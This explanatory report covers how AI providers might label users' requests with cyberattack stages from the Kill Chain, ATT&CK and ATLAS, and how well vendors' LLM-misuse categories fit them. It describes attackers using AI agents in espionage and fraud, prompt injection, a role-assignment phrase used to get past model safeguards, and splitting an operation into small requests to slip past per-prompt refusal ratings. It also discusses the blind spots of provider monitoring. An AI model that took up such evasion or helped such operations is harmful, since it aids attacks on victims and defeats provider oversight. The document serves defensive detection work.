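# Labelling AI requests with cyberattack stages to detect an attack in progress

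## Attack stages, and what an AI provider can see of them

An attack on a computer network usually takes many steps. The attacker picks a target, gets in, looks around, gains wider access and then steals or damages something. Security analysts sort these steps into named stages, so that someone who detects one step can work out what probably came before it and what may follow. Attackers now ask AI models for help with some of these steps, and the companies that run the models (AI providers) can attach the same stage names, called stage labels, to a request, a conversation or a whole account. Stage progression is a change over time in an account's labels that suggests an attack is advancing. A provider that notices it early enough may be able to stop the attack.

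Most of the labels come from two frameworks: the Cyber Kill Chain, which the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed, and ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit research organisation MITRE maintains. (MITRE also keeps a sister catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems.)

### The Cyber Kill Chain

"Kill chain" is a military term for the steps of an attack. US targeting doctrine lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2020) adapted the idea to network intrusions. The model is about ten years older than the 2020 date and draws on incidents from 2004 to 2010. The table shows its seven phases alongside an email that Lockheed Martin's incident response team caught on 3 March 2009.

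| Phase | What the attacker does | The email of March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets | Five recipients, and a genuine form copied from an aerospace institute's website |
| Weaponization | Joins an exploit (code that abuses a software flaw) and a remote access trojan into one deliverable file | A PDF with an encrypted backdoor installer hidden inside |
| Delivery | Sends the file to the target | An email in the name of a real employee of the institute |
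| Exploitation | Triggers the hidden code | A flaw in Adobe Acrobat that Adobe had announced but not yet patched |
| Installation | Places a backdoor on the machine | Program files disguised as part of Internet Explorer |
| Command and control | Opens a channel from the machine to the attacker's server | Ordinary-looking web requests to an outside address |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, alters or destroys data, or moves on to other machines | Never reached |

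The model is called a chain because each phase needs the one before it, so a defender who breaks any single link stops the attack. An analyst who detects the fifth phase can also assume that the first four have already succeeded, and can go back to look for their traces. Lockheed Martin's team put the model to use on 23 March 2009, when a third email arrived from the same attackers with a new sender, a new subject and a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw Microsoft did not yet know about. The defenders blocked the email because the attackers had reused the backdoor and one of the internet addresses from their earlier attempts. Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain*, the company's current page on the model, still presents the seven steps as ones an adversary "must complete".

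The model describes in detail how an intruder gains access, but only broadly what the intruder does afterwards. For example, copying a database, wiping a disk and moving to the next server all fall under phase seven.

### ATT&CK and its four levels

MITRE started ATT&CK in 2013 to describe that later part. Its researchers were running exercises on a section of MITRE's own network, in which one team imitated known attackers and another tried to detect them, and both teams needed a common vocabulary. The first public release, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018). MITRE draws its material mainly from published reports of real incidents. In version 20, the current one, the Enterprise part covers company networks and cloud services and has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026). Phones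 and industrial control systems have separate catalogues.

MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* define a tactic as the attacker's immediate goal in taking an action, and a technique as a way of reaching that goal. A sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique, and a procedure is what a particular attacker did.

When an intruder who controls one office computer tries to reach others, the tactic is Lateral Movement. One technique for it is Remote Services (T1021), which MITRE's *Remote Services* (2017) describes as using valid accounts to log in to a service that accepts remote connections. One of its sub-techniques is Remote Desktop Protocol (T1021.001), the Windows feature that lets a person work on a distant machine as if sitting in front of it. MITRE's page for that sub-technique, *Remote Services* (2020), includes a procedure used by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored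 group. The group used a stolen domain administrator account to reach a victim's domain controller, the server that governs log-ins across a Windows network.

The procedure is an event, while the three levels above it are categories, and the top one, the tactic, involves a judgement about the attacker's purpose. According to the same MITRE page, a group called APT3 switched on Remote Desktop to keep its access, and another, MirrorFace, used it to carry files out. Strom and colleagues therefore treat tactics as "tags", and one technique can have several. In their example, deleting files belongs with the evasion techniques if the attacker aims to avoid detection, and under Impact if the aim is to deprive the victim of the data.

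These are the tactics, in the order in which MITRE prints them:

| Tactic | The attacker's immediate goal |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning |
| Resource Development | Build, buy or steal what the operation needs |
| Initial Access | Get into the network |
| Execution | Run malicious code |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions |
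| Stealth | Hide, or pass for normal activity |
| Defense Impairment | Break the defender's security tools |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Learn how the victim's systems are laid out |
| Lateral Movement | Move to other machines |
| Collection | Gather the data of interest |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised machines |
| Exfiltration | Take the data out |
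| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data |

### A sequence against a set of goals

MITRE warns that the tactics are "unordered", although their printed order looks like a timeline. It adds that a single intrusion may not include all of them, because an attacker's goals change during the operation. An intruder who reaches a second machine will often look around again, so Discovery comes after Lateral Movement as well as before it. An attacker who buys access to a compromised network from a criminal broker doesn't need to break in. An attacker whose goal is sabotage can go straight to Impact without taking any data out.

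The kill chain's phases are ordered, so phase five is by definition further along than phase three. ATT&CK doesn't rank its tactics this way, so a provider that labels requests with them needs another way to measure how far an attack has progressed.

The two frameworks don't line up category by category either, and weaponization is the clearest mismatch. MITRE once covered it in a separate catalogue called PRE-ATT&CK, but none of its current tactics has that name. Most weaponization now falls under Resource Development, which covers developing malware and exploits, obtaining them ready-made and placing them on servers. But Resource Development is much broader, and also includes renting a server or creating a fake social media profile. Some weaponization also falls outside it. For example, the encryption that hid the installer in the 2009 PDF would probably now count as obfuscation, which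 is a Stealth technique. A provider that translated "weaponization" into "Resource Development" would therefore include some unrelated activity and miss some weaponization.

### Categories that change under the labels

MITRE has changed how it divides attackers' goals into tactics, though the goals themselves may well be stable. Strom and colleagues had expected tactics to stay "relatively static" because attackers' goals rarely change. Collection was at first part of Exfiltration, until MITRE decided that gathering data and removing it were distinct actions that a defender could detect in different places. MITRE added Impact in 2019, by which time ransomware and disk-wiping attacks no longer fit a scheme built around theft.

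The largest recent change came on 28 April 2026, when MITRE released version 19, which split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment (*Updates*, April 2026). It replaced version 18, which had been current since 28 October 2025 (*Version History*), and raised the number of Enterprise tactics from 14 to 15. Stealth covers attackers who hide from defences that still work. MITRE defines Defense Impairment as covering "direct interference with defensive systems", such as switching off antivirus software or disabling a log.

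The new numbering complicates the use of labels assigned earlier. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of the company's security software, explains that Stealth now uses the old ID of Defense Evasion, TA0005, while Defense Impairment has a new one, TA0112. Stored alerts keep their original labels, so a search for TA0005 returns both old Defense Evasion alerts and new Stealth alerts, though the ID now covers a narrower set of behaviour. MITRE also withdrew the technique Impair Defenses, T1562, and merged it and two of its sub-techniques into a new technique, T1685.

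Suppose an account asks a model how to disable a security program in March 2026 and again in May. A provider that uses the current version of ATT&CK at the time of each request will label the first TA0005 and the second TA0112. Anyone who counts new tactics as a sign of progress will wrongly record that the account has moved to a new stage of an attack.

Converting old labels to v19 is partly mechanical. The security vendor D3 Security notes in *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026) that most technique IDs survived and that MITRE published a conversion table for the rest. Labels that record techniques are therefore fairly easy to convert. A label that records only "Defense Evasion" is harder, because someone has to go back and decide whether the user wanted to hide from the defences or break them, and MITRE files some techniques under both. A provider should at least store the ATT&CK version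 number with each label, since MITRE keeps old versions online.

An AI provider's attack labels can go out of date when the framework behind them changes. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used version 18 of MITRE ATT&CK to label the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned, the largest public exercise of this kind among the works discussed here. Its largest tactic category, Defense Evasion, had already been out of date for five weeks when the paper was published in June 2026.

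### What a provider sees

MITRE and Lockheed Martin designed their frameworks for people who defend a network and can read its logs. An AI provider instead has the prompts that users type, the files they paste in and the model's answers. When the model works as an agent, the provider also has the model's tool calls, which are commands to other software, and their results. It also has account data such as sign-up details, payment records and log-in times. Guru and colleagues used activity from Anthropic's chat service, coding agent and programming interface, along with threat indicators from inside and outside the company and the output of classifiers, which are automated filters that flag suspect content.

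An AI provider can't see what happens on the victim's machines. MITRE's advice for detecting Remote Desktop abuse is to look for a log-in followed shortly by unusual programs, file access or movement to other machines, and all of that evidence is on the victim's machines. A provider whose user asks for a Remote Desktop script usually can't tell whether anyone ran it, or against whom. Guru and colleagues discuss a user who plainly intends harm and builds working malware with the model, while Anthropic has no evidence that anyone deployed it. The provider also can't see what a user does by hand or with a competitor's model. If an account's labels stop at Resource Development, the user may have given up or may have carried out the rest of the attack by other means.

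Weaponization happens on the attacker's own equipment, so Lockheed Martin's analysts could only reconstruct it from the file that arrived. The provider has one advantage over the network defender, which is that it can see the malware being written, before there is a victim, if the attacker uses a model to help write it.

How much a provider can see of the later stages depends on how the attacker uses the model. Someone who asks for advice in a chat window reveals only what they choose to type. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers connected Anthropic's coding agent to penetration-testing tools and let it run commands itself, so a good part of the operation passed through Anthropic's systems.

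### Ordinary requests in a telling order

System administrators also carry out most of the individual steps of an attack, so a request for help with one of them can look innocent. Strom and colleagues give the example of ipconfig, a Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. ATT&CK lists it under Discovery because attackers use it to orient themselves, but people with a broken connection run it far more often. Strom and colleagues argue that an alert for every use would be excessive, but that a record of each use may be worth keeping for later reference.

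Stage labelling applies the same reasoning to AI accounts. A user might ask on Monday how to list every computer in a Windows domain, and on Tuesday for a script that logs in to a list of machines with one administrator's password. On Thursday the user asks for a script that finds payroll files in shared folders and compresses them, and on Friday for a way to upload large archives to an outside server in small pieces. A provider could label these requests Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection and Exfiltration. No single request would justify a ban, but together they resemble a theft in progress. However, an administrator moving a company to a new payroll system might ask for the same four things.

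Any monitor of this kind will miss some bad cases and flag some harmless ones, and researchers measure these mistakes with three quantities. Recall is the share of bad cases that the monitor catches. Precision is the share of its flags that are right. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake.

As an invented example, suppose a provider has 10,000 accounts and attackers run 20 of them. The monitor flags 16 of the attackers' accounts and 100 other accounts.

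- Recall is 16 out of 20, or 80%.
- Precision is 16 out of 116, or about 14%.
- The false positive rate is 100 out of 9,980, or about 1%.

Even with a false positive rate of 1%, about six of every seven flagged accounts are innocent, because harmless accounts far outnumber attackers. If the provider had 100,000 accounts and still only 20 attackers, a monitor with the same recall and false positive rate would flag roughly 1,000 harmless accounts while catching 16 attackers, and precision would fall below 2%.

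## Catalogues of what attackers ask AI for

ATT&CK describes what attackers do to their victims. In February 2024, Microsoft proposed a separate vocabulary for what attackers ask of large language models (LLMs). *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*, which came from joint research with OpenAI, presents this vocabulary as a list of nine "LLM-themed TTPs" (tactics, techniques and procedures, meaning how an attacker works). Microsoft said it was working with MITRE to add the entries to ATT&CK or ATLAS. OpenAI adopted the list later that year and calls its version the LLM ATT&CK framework.

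The entries could only serve as stage labels if they were stages, and most of them aren't.

### Five groups and nine entries

Microsoft's analysts identified internet infrastructure belonging to known attacker groups and shared the details with OpenAI, so that OpenAI could look for misuse of its platform. Microsoft then profiled five state-linked groups and sorted each group's requests under labels.

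| Group | Linked to | Some of what it asked about | Microsoft's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Satellite communication protocols, radar imaging, basic file-handling scripts | Reconnaissance, scripting |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Experts on North Korea's nuclear programme, text for phishing emails, a known Windows flaw | Reconnaissance, scripting, social engineering, vulnerability research |
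| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Phishing emails, including one aimed at prominent feminists, and ways to disable antivirus software | Social engineering, scripting, anomaly detection evasion |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Technologies and their vulnerabilities, translations, commands for deeper access to a system | Reconnaissance, scripting, social engineering, operational command techniques |
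| Salmon Typhoon | China | Intelligence agencies, coding errors, ways of concealing things in an operating system, technical papers to translate | Reconnaissance, scripting, operational command techniques, technical translation |

The requests were modest. Microsoft and OpenAI had found no significant attacks that used the models they monitored, and no especially new attack methods.

The next table lists the nine entries Microsoft proposed for general use. The last column compares them with the stages in ATT&CK and the kill chain, and isn't part of Microsoft's list.

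| Entry | What Microsoft means by it | Is it a stage? |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-informed reconnaissance | Gathering usable intelligence on technologies and potential vulnerabilities | Yes: Reconnaissance |
| LLM-enhanced scripting techniques | Writing or refining scripts that could serve an attack, or basic scripting and troubleshooting | No, a kind of work |
| LLM-aided development | Developing tools and programs, including malware | No, a kind of work |
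| LLM-supported social engineering | Help with translation and communication, probably to make contact with targets or manipulate them | No, a method |
| LLM-assisted vulnerability research | Understanding and finding flaws that an attacker could exploit | No, a kind of work |
| LLM-optimized payload crafting | Creating and refining payloads, the harmful code that an attack delivers | Nearly: weaponization in the kill chain |
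| LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion | Helping malicious activity blend in with normal behaviour or traffic | Yes: Stealth |
| LLM-directed security feature bypass | Getting round two-factor authentication, CAPTCHAs and other access controls | No, an obstacle that can come up at several stages |
| LLM-advised resource development | Developing and modifying tools, and planning operations | Yes: Resource Development, though ATT&CK's tactic is broader |

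Scripting is the clearest example of an entry that isn't an attack stage. Attackers need scripts at every point from scanning a target to copying out its files, and Microsoft applied the label to all five groups. Crimson Sandstorm's scripting requests included code to run a task whenever a user signs in, to interact with remote servers and to email information out of a system. If the group meant to use this code on a victim's network, an analyst using ATT&CK could label the three requests Persistence, Command and Control, and Exfiltration. Microsoft's list puts all three under scripting, so an account could make them in turn without its label changing.

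The entries also overlap. Developing a tool fits the definitions of both "development" and "resource development", so two analysts could label it differently and both be correct.

The list also doesn't quite match the evidence behind it. Microsoft used seven different labels for the five groups, and two of them, "LLM-refined operational command techniques" and "LLM-aided technical translation and explanation", are missing from the list of nine. Four of the nine (development, payload crafting, security feature bypass and resource development) aren't used for any of the groups. Microsoft explains that the list also draws on "other potential misuse of AI", so part of it is a forecast.

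Omitting the translation label does little harm, but omitting operational command techniques is more serious. Microsoft used that label for Charcoal Typhoon's attempts to get deeper access and control, which it considered typical of an attacker who has already broken in. None of the nine entries is specific to what attackers do after breaking in, so a provider that used only these nine would have no label for Lateral Movement, Collection or Exfiltration.

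### OpenAI's additions

OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) applies Microsoft's list to individual requests. The case study is about a suspected China-based group of the same name. In May 2024, an outside source told OpenAI that the group was emailing malware to OpenAI employees, disguised as requests for help with ChatGPT. OpenAI examined the infrastructure behind the emails and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that also used it. The case study gives twelve examples of what those accounts asked for.

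| Label | SweetSpecter's requests |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Vulnerabilities in various applications; specific CVE numbers (the public IDs of known flaws); how to find copies of Log4j, a common logging library, with the critical Log4Shell flaw; content management systems popular abroad; how internet-wide scanners work |
| Vulnerability research | How to use sqlmap, a tool for attacking the databases behind websites, to upload a web shell (a script that gives remote control of a server); how to exploit a car manufacturer's infrastructure |
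| Scripting | Code to send text messages through a communication service; debugging an extension for a security tool |
| Development | Debugging part of a larger framework that sends text messages to numbers the attacker chooses |
| Social engineering | Themes that would interest government employees, and attachment names that would avoid blocking; variations on a job recruitment message |

The two text-messaging requests are hard to tell apart, but one is labelled scripting and the other development. A monitor that treated every new label as progress would record a step forward between them. It would record no step between a request to understand a flaw and the web shell request, which concerns taking control of a server, because both have the same label.

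The labels are also a poor guide to how far SweetSpecter's attack had progressed. Five of the twelve listed requests count as reconnaissance, but according to OpenAI, the group was already sending phishing emails, which belong to the kill chain's delivery phase, during the period when it used the accounts.

By the following year OpenAI had begun to add categories. Its *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer who hid Windows malware inside a fake gaming tool. OpenAI filed most of the listed requests under development, but it used a new label, "LLM-Assisted Post-Compromise Activity", for a request to debug code that would send the attacker a Telegram message whenever the malware infected another victim.

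OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), an October case study on accounts that appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminals, uses the same label much more broadly. The label includes scripts to extract passwords and cookies from browsers, read cryptocurrency wallets, monitor or replace what a victim copies to the clipboard, and send the results out through Telegram. In ATT&CK these would fall under at least Credential Access, Collection and Exfiltration. OpenAI had filled the gap Microsoft left in the later stages of an attack, but it used one label for nearly everything an intruder does after getting in.

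OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a companion case from the same month on phishing and scripting support, covers accounts whose activity fitted the needs of Chinese intelligence, with targets that included Taiwan's semiconductor industry. It merges categories in a different way, with the label "LLM-Assisted Reconnaissance and Discovery". ATT&CK separates these two because Reconnaissance is mainly preparation for an attack, while Discovery happens inside the victim's systems. If an account spends a week researching a company and then asks for help interpreting a map of the company's internal network, the user has probably broken into the network in the meantime. This is the change a provider would most want to notice, but the merged label is the same before and after it.

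OpenAI also reworded some labels, for example changing "LLM-supported social engineering" to "LLM-Assisted Social Engineering". Software that compares labels letter by letter will count these two as different, even though they mean the same thing.

### Microsoft's return to attack stages

OpenAI was still using the LLM ATT&CK categories in October 2025. Microsoft had dropped them from its main account of the subject by the following spring. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026), published in March, arranges attackers' uses of AI by stage of attack instead. The early headings are reconnaissance, resource development, and social engineering and initial access. For what happens after a break-in, Microsoft uses seven headings that are also ATT&CK tactics:

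- **Discovery:** summarising configuration data and logs to learn how a company's systems fit together.
- **Lateral movement:** analysing which systems trust each other, to find a path between them.
- **Persistence:** adapting scripts and scheduled tasks so that they look legitimate.
- **Privilege escalation:** interpreting error messages from failed attempts to gain more access.
- **Collection:** turning a broad aim into a structured search for passwords or financial records.
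- **Exfiltration:** picking out the most valuable data, so that there is less to transfer.
- **Impact:** using stolen data to decide on a ransom and write the demand.

These seven headings suit a monitor that tracks progress through attack stages much better than "post-compromise activity" does. The evidence under them is thinner, though. Microsoft names particular groups in the parts on preparation, fake identities and malware, but none under these headings.

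The scheme's categories also overlap. Much of the post concerns North Korean IT workers who obtain remote jobs under false identities. Microsoft puts their requests for lists of names and email address formats under reconnaissance, then lists the generation of names and email formats again under social engineering and initial access. It also uses "operational persistence" to describe how these workers keep their jobs, which can involve requests as ordinary as help answering an email. In ATT&CK, Persistence means keeping a foothold in a system. A worker who already has a company laptop and a login may be doing both, but nobody could tell that from the wording of the request.

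### The same request under different labels

The organisations' labels show how much a label depends on who assigns it. Two kinds of request came up often enough to compare. The first is a question about a publicly known flaw. Emerald Sleet, for example, asked about Follina, a vulnerability in a Windows support tool. The second is a request for help with command-and-control (C2) servers and with tunnels, which carry an attacker's traffic through other machines or inside other connections.

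| Request | Organisation and date | Where it filed the request |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding Follina | Microsoft, February 2024 | Vulnerability research |
| Understanding Follina | Microsoft, March 2026 | Reconnaissance |
| Information on specific CVE numbers | OpenAI, October 2024 | Reconnaissance |
| Moving a C2 server to sturdier software | OpenAI, June 2025 | Development |
| Building C2 servers and tunnels | OpenAI, October 2025 | Infrastructure profiling |
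| Building C2 servers and tunnels | Microsoft, March 2026 | Resource development |

The disagreement about known flaws comes from the original definitions. Microsoft defined reconnaissance as gathering intelligence on technologies "and potential vulnerabilities", and vulnerability research as understanding and identifying "potential vulnerabilities". A question about Follina fits both definitions. In the same post, Microsoft filed Charcoal Typhoon's research into vulnerabilities under reconnaissance and Emerald Sleet's under vulnerability research. OpenAI's examples suggest a reasonable boundary between reading about a flaw and planning to exploit it, but the case study doesn't include such a rule.

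The disagreement about C2 is harder to explain. "Profiling" infrastructure sounds like studying the target's systems, but the requests OpenAI filed there were for building the attacker's own. Microsoft's description of the activity in 2026 matches OpenAI's almost word for word, down to the types of proxy and remote desktop tunnel, but Microsoft put it under resource development. ATT&CK also puts preparing servers for an operation under Resource Development.

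*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 AI models would assist with romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, divided a fraud into six stages and wrote two prompts for each. They also mapped the LLM ATT&CK labels onto the stages and placed infrastructure profiling under intelligence gathering, which is the more natural reading of the label. An analyst who combined their mapping with OpenAI's labels would conclude that the criminals building C2 servers were still researching their targets.

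In the same mapping, "LLM-supported social engineering" belongs to two stages. One is falsification, in which the fraudster creates a false identity, website or document. The other is engagement and execution, in which the fraudster contacts the victim, builds trust and gets the money. There may be no victim at the first stage, and by the end of the second the victim may have lost their savings, but a monitor that relied on the label alone couldn't distinguish the two. Mai and colleagues call their mapping approximate, and fraud has different stages from a network intrusion, so some mismatch was likely. Even so, their table shows that the vocabulary had drifted by 2026. They cite Microsoft's 2024 post as the source of their labels, but three of the labels in the table (strategic planning, infrastructure profiling and post-compromise activity) are not among the post's nine entries.

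Microsoft and OpenAI label some requests the same way. Both file phishing text under social engineering. Microsoft put Crimson Sandstorm's attempts to disable antivirus software under anomaly detection evasion, and OpenAI used the same label when ScopeCreep's developer wanted Windows Defender to ignore certain files. Since version 19, ATT&CK would put both cases under Defense Impairment. The labels work best for requests with an obvious purpose, and worst for the research and coding that make up much of what attackers ask for.

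Adding up different companies' label counts would therefore be a mistake, as would tracking an attacker from one company's model to another's by label alone. A single provider can avoid much of this problem by writing down its labelling rules and recording two things about each request: the kind of work and the ATT&CK tactic it would serve. Crimson Sandstorm's code for emailing information out of a system would then be labelled scripting in the first field and, if the evidence supported it, Exfiltration in the second. Only the second field would be used to judge whether an attack is progressing. The "LLM ATT&CK Navigator" that Guru and colleagues used for Anthropic's banned accounts has a name confusingly similar to that of OpenAI's framework, but it uses MITRE's standard tactics and techniques.

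### AI techniques in ATT&CK

MITRE hasn't adopted Microsoft's nine entries as a set. It has instead added techniques one at a time, under tactics that already existed.

The broadest label is an older sub-technique called Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007), which belongs to Resource Development. MITRE uses it for attackers who obtain access to AI tools, whether for reconnaissance, basic scripts, social engineering or payloads. Its examples include a script that an LLM wrote for the attackers behind destructive attacks in Poland in 2025, and a group that appears to have used AI-generated images. The label records a useful fact for someone investigating a break-in, but it is almost useless to an AI provider because it applies to every attacker with an account.

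MITRE created two more specific techniques on 25 March 2026, in time for version 19 in April. The first is T1682, *Query Public AI Services* (2026), which is listed under Reconnaissance. It covers attackers who use a public AI service to gather and analyse information about possible targets: who works at an organisation, what technology it uses, which business partners an attacker could imitate, or what embarrassing facts might help with extortion. One example is Kimsuky, a North Korean group that "used LLMs to identify think tanks, government organizations, and experts". Kimsuky overlaps with Emerald Sleet, and the description closely matches what Microsoft reported in 2024, so at least that part of Microsoft's list has a counterpart in ATT&CK.

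MITRE warns that targets, unlike the AI provider, will seldom see this research happening, and advises them to focus on related stages such as Initial Access.

The other addition is T1683, Generate Content, which ATT&CK lists under Resource Development. MITRE's *Generate Content* (2026) applies it to text, sound, pictures and video that support an operation, for instance by making a false identity more convincing. It has one sub-technique for written content and another for audio-visual content. MITRE's *Generate Content* page on the second includes synthetic voices, forged identity documents and video altered during a live call. Malicious code belongs under the techniques for developing capabilities instead. The technique also covers material that people produce without AI, so the label alone isn't evidence that an attacker used a model.

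MITRE lists T1683 among the preparatory techniques but notes that attackers may also create content during an operation, so the tactic alone can make an attack in progress look like preparation. MITRE's own examples come from later in an attack. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, the attackers had the company's coding agent, Claude Code, document each phase, including the passwords it had harvested. In a breach of Mexican government systems, which MITRE's *Generate Content* (2026) page on written content cites, the attacker told Claude Code to forge tax compliance certificates from data that custom scripts had already collected.

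A request for a convincing email that appears to come from a company's IT department might fit any of four labels in version 20 of MITRE ATT&CK. Rees's study guide to that version, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, lists Phishing for Information under Reconnaissance, Generate Content under Resource Development, Phishing under Initial Access and Social Engineering under Stealth. Generate Content is the safest choice for a provider that has seen only the drafting, because the others require a guess about what the user will do with the email.

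In October 2026 MITRE announced that version 20 of ATT&CK had added "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" to the Enterprise part. Rees lists Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) and Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) among the new entries, both under Execution. In a prompt injection, an attacker gives a model instructions that its operator wouldn't want it to follow, either by typing them in or by hiding them in a web page or file that the model reads. These attacks target the model itself, and MITRE already had a separate catalogue for attacks on models.

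### ATLAS

That catalogue is ATLAS, which MITRE has maintained since 2020. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from recent work with companies, with particular attention to language models and agents.

The July version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. Two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, have no counterpart in ATT&CK. The other 14 have the same names as ATT&CK tactics, or names that ATT&CK used before version 19, but different targets. In ATLAS, Exfiltration means stealing AI models, data or other information about an AI system, and Lateral Movement means moving through a victim's AI environment, perhaps to where the victim stores its models. If a user asks a chatbot for help stealing payroll files, the request fits Exfiltration in ATT&CK but not in ATLAS, because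 the payroll system is not an AI system.

A stage label therefore needs its framework's name as well as the version. For example, ATLAS still has a tactic called Defense Evasion and links it to the ATT&CK ID that now belongs to Stealth.

Some accounts need labels from both catalogues. Microsoft has seen attackers try to get past a model's safeguards by giving it a respectable role, with prompts such as "Respond as a trusted cybersecurity analyst." A user who does this and then obtains malware has attacked an AI system and also prepared an attack on someone else. ATLAS covers the first act and ATT&CK the second. If a provider combined them into one sequence, the user would appear further along in an attack than they are.

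ATLAS also has at least one entry for attacks that criminals or spies carry out with AI. The entry, *Generate Malicious Commands*, covers using a language model to write commands during an attack, so that the commands keep changing and are harder to recognise. Its example is LAMEHUG, malware from APT28, a Russian group that overlaps with Forest Blizzard. LAMEHUG sent requests to a model on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, and the replies contained commands to run on the victim's system. ATT&CK records the same malware under T1588.007, which covers obtaining AI tools and belongs to the Resource Development tactic, even though the attackers were already inside the victim's network when LAMEHUG requested the commands.

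## What a stage label on a request means

Labelling a request means assigning it one or more ATT&CK tactics, which are attackers' goals, or deciding that none fits. The labeller can be an analyst, a language model given written rules, or a classifier trained on examples.

A hypothetical account makes five requests over two weeks. Each request has an obvious tactic, and each would make sense from either an administrator or an intruder.

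| Request | Tactic | An administrator's reason | An intruder's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of a firm's public subdomains (addresses such as mail.example.com) | Reconnaissance | Check which of the firm's own sites are still online | Find a neglected site to break into |
| Help setting up a rented server | Resource Development | Create somewhere to keep backups | Create somewhere to run the attack from |
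| A script that lists the accounts in a Windows domain | Discovery | Find accounts of people who have left | Find accounts worth taking over |
| A script that copies a program to many machines | Lateral Movement | Install the backup software | Spread malware |
| A way to upload a compressed folder to an outside server | Exfiltration | Send the first backup off site | Take stolen files out |

As with the payroll requests described earlier, an administrator could easily need all five. The labels in the second column are correct for both people because each label names the goal the request would serve in an attack, whether or not there is one.

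### Several labels, or none

A labeller can give each tactic a probability instead of a plain yes or no. For a request x and a tactic t, let p_t(x) be the probability that t applies to x. The provider chooses a threshold θ, and the request's labels are all the tactics that reach it:

L(x) = { t : p_t(x) ≥ θ }

One request can serve several goals, so the probabilities for the 15 tactics don't have to add up to 1. Suppose the copying script also starts the program on each machine. A labeller might give it 0.8 for Lateral Movement, 0.6 for Execution and less than 0.1 for everything else. The request then gets both labels at a threshold of 0.5, only Lateral Movement at 0.7, and none at 0.9. An account can therefore appear to enter or skip a stage depending on where the provider sets the threshold.

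Some labelling schemes allow only one tactic per request. This produces a simple sequence, but here it would leave out Execution. Without a "none" option, such a scheme would also assign a tactic to harmless requests. For a general-purpose chatbot, "none" should be by far the most common label.

An empty result can mean the labeller is confident no tactic applies, as with a request for a cake recipe. It can also mean several tactics were plausible but none reached the threshold. A provider that stores the probabilities can tell these cases apart and apply a new threshold to old requests.

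### One prompt or a whole account

The provider also has to decide how much text gets a single set of labels. The smallest practical unit is one prompt. The provider knows exactly when the user sent it and can label it before the model answers, which leaves time to block the answer. But many prompts mean very little by themselves. For example, "Now do the same for the other server" could belong to any tactic or none.

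Splitting a job into small requests makes this worse. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose a way to decide which security requests a model should refuse. They rate prompts one at a time, which they list as a limitation because an attacker can divide an operation into parts that each seem to contribute little.

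Labelling a passage of several consecutive messages restores some of the missing context, but someone has to decide where each passage starts and ends. If the user asks for the account list and the copying script in one sitting, a single passage covering both requests gets the Discovery and Lateral Movement labels together. Splitting it into two passages would show the user moving from one stage to the other.

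Labelling a whole session avoids that decision and gives the labeller the full conversation. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) labels sessions with a detector that marks which items on a list of harmful capabilities each session produced. However, a session's labels have no order. This matters most when the model works as an agent, because one long run could include everything from listing accounts to uploading files.

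A summary of an account covers the most activity in the least text, and Guru and colleagues took their labels from such summaries. But the labeller can't label anything the summary's writer left out, and a writer who already suspects the user may describe "a list of domain accounts" as "a list of the victim's accounts". The order of events is also lost unless the summary includes dates.

For tracking change over time, the best compromise is probably to label each prompt while letting the labeller read the conversation up to that point. This keeps the timing of each request, which a single label for a month of activity would lose, and the provider can still combine the labels by session or account later.

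### Words, outputs and tool results

A labeller can use the user's request, the model's output and the actions of the model's tools. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows a request through a typical application, from the user's prompt to the model's plan for using tools, the results of those tools and the final answer. It recommends that operators keep records at each point to detect attacks on the application itself. The same records would help a provider label attacks that users carry out with a model.

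Each kind of record supports a different conclusion about the account list:

- The prompt shows that the user wants a script to list the accounts in a domain.
- The model's output shows that the user now has one, if the script works.
- A tool result with 400 account names in it suggests that the script has run inside a real domain.

Even the tool result doesn't show whether the user had permission. An administrator's agent would return the same names.

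Tool results are also the evidence a provider is most likely to lack. In the application that Zhang and colleagues describe, client software runs the tools and passes the results back to the model. If the client runs on the user's own computer, the provider depends on that computer for an accurate record. A user who runs a script by hand produces no tool results.

Linder and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings can be identical for a model that explains how to do something and an agent that does it. They suggest recording the difference as a separate property, because an organisation may want to allow the explanation but forbid the action. Stage labels have the same weakness, because a script for listing accounts and an agent's search through a live domain can both get the label Discovery.

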